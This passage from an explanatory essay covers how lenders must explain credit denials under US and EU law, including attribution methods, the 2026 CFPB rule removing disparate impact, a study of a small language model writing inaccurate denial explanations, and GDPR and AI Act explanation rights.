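| Short history | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The barely approved applicants have exactly 4 points, all from a default. Compared with them, her reasons are high debt and short history, and the notice omits her default. Compared with all applicants, her default comes first. The lender could also count applicants with 2 points as having "barely passed". They are four times as common in the pool, so including them would put the default first again, with a difference of 3.2, compared with 0.2 for each of the other flags.

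The commentary also bars a lender from leaving out a principal reason. The applicant could fairly object that her default must be one, since removing it alone would have got her the loan. But the lender could reply that it used a method the commentary expressly permits.

Because this lender's score is a sum of points, the differences in the table are also its Shapley values for each baseline. An attribution therefore fits the duty almost perfectly when a model adds up points. Many modern models don't, so they have no "average score for each factor" to compare with. The commentary accepts any other method that gives substantially similar results, but for these models it is unclear what the results should be similar to.

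That wording also allows counterfactuals. The applicant's two counterfactuals identify the same flags as the two comparisons. She would also learn from a counterfactual that she has to remove both smaller flags, which a list of reasons doesn't show. The commentary doesn't require the lender to tell her this, and some lenders may prefer not to, since applicants tend to take a counterfactual as a promise.

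### The withdrawn guidance

The bureau used to give more specific advice about AI. CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2023) told lenders not to rely on the checklist in the bureau's sample forms when the listed reasons did not accurately identify the real ones. Covington's *CFPB Circular on AI Credit Denials at Odds With Existing Law* (2023), a law firm's article, argued that the circular conflicted with the law and created uncertainty, and objected that the bureau had not consulted the public.

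According to the CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance*, the bureau withdrew 67 documents on May 12, 2025, including this circular and a 2022 circular on complex algorithms. The National Consumer Law Center's *Federal Agency Interpretation* points out that the bureau did not question the content of any of them in its withdrawal notice.

The withdrawal probably makes little difference to the checklist question, because a lender that ticks an inaccurate reason still violates the commentary, whatever technology it uses. Covington's criticism is more plausible if it concerns how much detail a lender must give, because the commentary accepts reasons as brief as "length of residence".

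### When a language model writes the reasons

Some developers pass attributions to a language model, which writes the explanation. In *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (August 2026), Pratama and Tseng checked whether the text matched the attributions. They built a credit model from a dataset of 32,581 loan applications and combined its SHAP and LIME scores. They then gave the four strongest factors and their directions to phi-2, a small language model Microsoft released in 2023.

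In one reported case, a 34-year-old renter with an income of $92,000 asked to borrow $92,000 for a business venture, and the credit model estimated a 94% risk of default.

| Feature | Attribution (+ raises risk) | What the text said |
|---|---|---|
| Loan amount | +0.33 | Nothing |
| Renting | Raises risk | Raises risk |
| Business venture | −0.07 | Raises risk |
| Income | −0.06 | Raises risk |
| Age | −0.01 | Raises risk |

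Three of the four claims were wrong about whether a factor helped or hurt the applicant, and the text left out the largest factor, a loan as big as the applicant's yearly income. A lender that sent this text would give inaccurate reasons. It would also tell the applicant that their age, a factor whose use ECOA restricts, had counted against them, when it had slightly helped.

One case can't show how often this happens, and phi-2 is far weaker than the language models of late 2026. The paper is also inconsistent about which factors phi-2 was given. In one place it says phi-2 reversed three of the four factors provided, but elsewhere it says age was not one of the four. Phi-2 may have taken the age from the applicant's profile, which was also in the prompt.

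Pratama and Tseng propose checking automatically that the text names only factors from the list, gives each the right direction, and mentions the largest. The checks would have caught the errors here, and a lender could send a standard form whenever a text fails. But they compare the text only with the attributions, which may be a poor basis for a notice. SHAP and LIME shared eight of their ten most important features in this study, but only one of their top three. Income raised the predicted risk for about half of the applicants and lowered it for the rest, so a lender couldn't safely attach a fixed phrase such as "income too low" to that feature.

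Even an accurate attribution can produce an unhelpful reason. A record of past default ranked 16th of 17 features, while the loan grade, which according to the paper already reflects that record, ranked second. A notice based on these attributions would cite the loan grade and omit the default. It would describe the model accurately, but the applicant would learn little more than that her score was too low, which is not an acceptable reason under Regulation B.

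### The test of a group

A lender can give every applicant accurate reasons and still deny one group far more often than another. Suppose 10% of group A and 30% of group B have a recent default, and the other two flags are equally common in both. The original lender then denies 7.5% of group A and 22.5% of group B. Its model doesn't use group membership, so an auditor who changed only the group on an application would find no effect.

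CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026) describes disparate impact as a disproportionate effect of a policy that is neutral on its face. Disparate treatment means treating people differently because of a protected characteristic such as race. Audits that swap names on applications mainly look for disparate treatment, so a lender could pass one while its policy had a large disparate impact.

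A disparity alone does not make a policy illegal, since the lender can justify the policy. Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026) describes the regulation's old test, which allowed a policy that served a legitimate business need unless less harmful means would serve it as well. For example, the original lender could deny only applicants with 6 points, which would lower the denial rates to 2.5% and 7.5%. The gap would shrink from 15 percentage points to 5, but group B would still be three times as likely to be denied. Whether this rule would serve the lender as well depends on how many of the newly approved borrowers repay, which no explanation of the model can show.

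### Does ECOA still cover disparate impact?

The Federal Reserve Board added this "effects test" to Regulation B in 1977. It relied on congressional reports, one of which said courts and agencies were free to consider the effects of a lender's practices. In April 2026 the CFPB removed the test and declared that ECOA does not authorize disparate-impact claims. It argues that the Act lacks the effects wording that has supported such claims under other laws. The Supreme Court accepted disparate-impact claims for employment in 1971 and for housing in 2015, but it has never ruled on whether ECOA allows them.

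The change took effect on July 21, 2026 (US Government Accountability Office, *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau*, 2026). According to the report, the bureau itself said some consumers may have less legal protection. The change did not alter the duty to give reasons.

Lawyers disagree about the new rule. Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB's Final Rule Recalibrates Fair Lending Enforcement* (2026) defends it as a return to the text of the Act, while NCLC's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B* says it destroys the bureau's ability to enforce fair lending. Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* says it is unclear whether courts will agree with the bureau.

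Courts may soon have to decide. On October 29, 2026, the National Urban League and an association of community developers sued to restore the old protections. The NCLC, which represents them, announced the suit in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026). Law360's *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules* calls this the second suit against the rule.

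Lenders still need to compare groups in the meantime. The rule does not affect disparate-impact claims under the Fair Housing Act, which covers mortgages, or under state law (Financial Services Perspectives, 2026). Fourteen state attorneys general said in September that they would keep enforcing civil rights protections, including in lending (Smith, 2026, *NFHA Commends State Attorneys General for Affirming Key Antidiscrimination Protections*).

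New Jersey has adopted its own disparate-impact rule, and the Mortgage Bankers Association has asked a federal court to strike it down. The association argues that the rule pushes lenders toward race-conscious choices, which it says federal law forbids (Romero, 2026, *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule*). The two kinds of discrimination law are in tension here, because a lender has to look at race to find a racial disparity. But the lender could respond by choosing a different model that still doesn't use race to score applicants.

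### Explanations under EU law

The EU also restricts neutral policies that put a racial group at a disadvantage, but its main rules on automated decisions give rights to individuals. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions about them. The Court of Justice interpreted this phrase in February 2025 in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22). The case began when a mobile phone company refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment.

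The Court held that the customer was entitled to a concise and intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually used to reach the result. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough. If a company says an explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must show the information to the authority or court, which then decides how much the customer may see.

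The Court added that it might be enough to tell the customer to what extent different personal data would have led to a different result. This comes close to the counterfactual explanations that Wachter and colleagues had proposed in 2017 with the GDPR in mind. But the Court left the decision to the national court, and the judgment can be read more strictly. The original lender's applicant might learn that she would have got the loan without her default, but she would not learn what role her debt or credit history played. A list of Shapley values covers all three flags, but without an explanation she may find it no easier to understand than a formula. Giving her both of her counterfactuals, with a short description of the points and the threshold, would be much safer than relying on either method alone.

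The GDPR right applies to decisions based solely on automated processing. Article 86 of the AI Act also covers decisions that people make based on a high-risk AI system's output, if the decision significantly affects someone. Systems that assess people's creditworthiness are generally high-risk under the Act. According to the passage that Goethals and colleagues quote, whoever uses the system must clearly explain what part the system played and what the decision was mainly based on.

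Goethals and colleagues presume that this includes why the system produced its output for that person. If so, an attribution or a counterfactual could supply part of the explanation, but not what a loan officer did with the score. On a narrower reading, a bank could describe how its staff use the score without explaining the score itself.

An amendment postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). For credit scoring, they now begin on December 2, 2027. Article 86 is in a different chapter from those duties, but it depends on the Act's definition of a high-risk system, so a loan applicant probably can't rely on it before that date. Even then, it will apply only where EU law does not already provide the same right, so it will matter most when a person makes the final decision.
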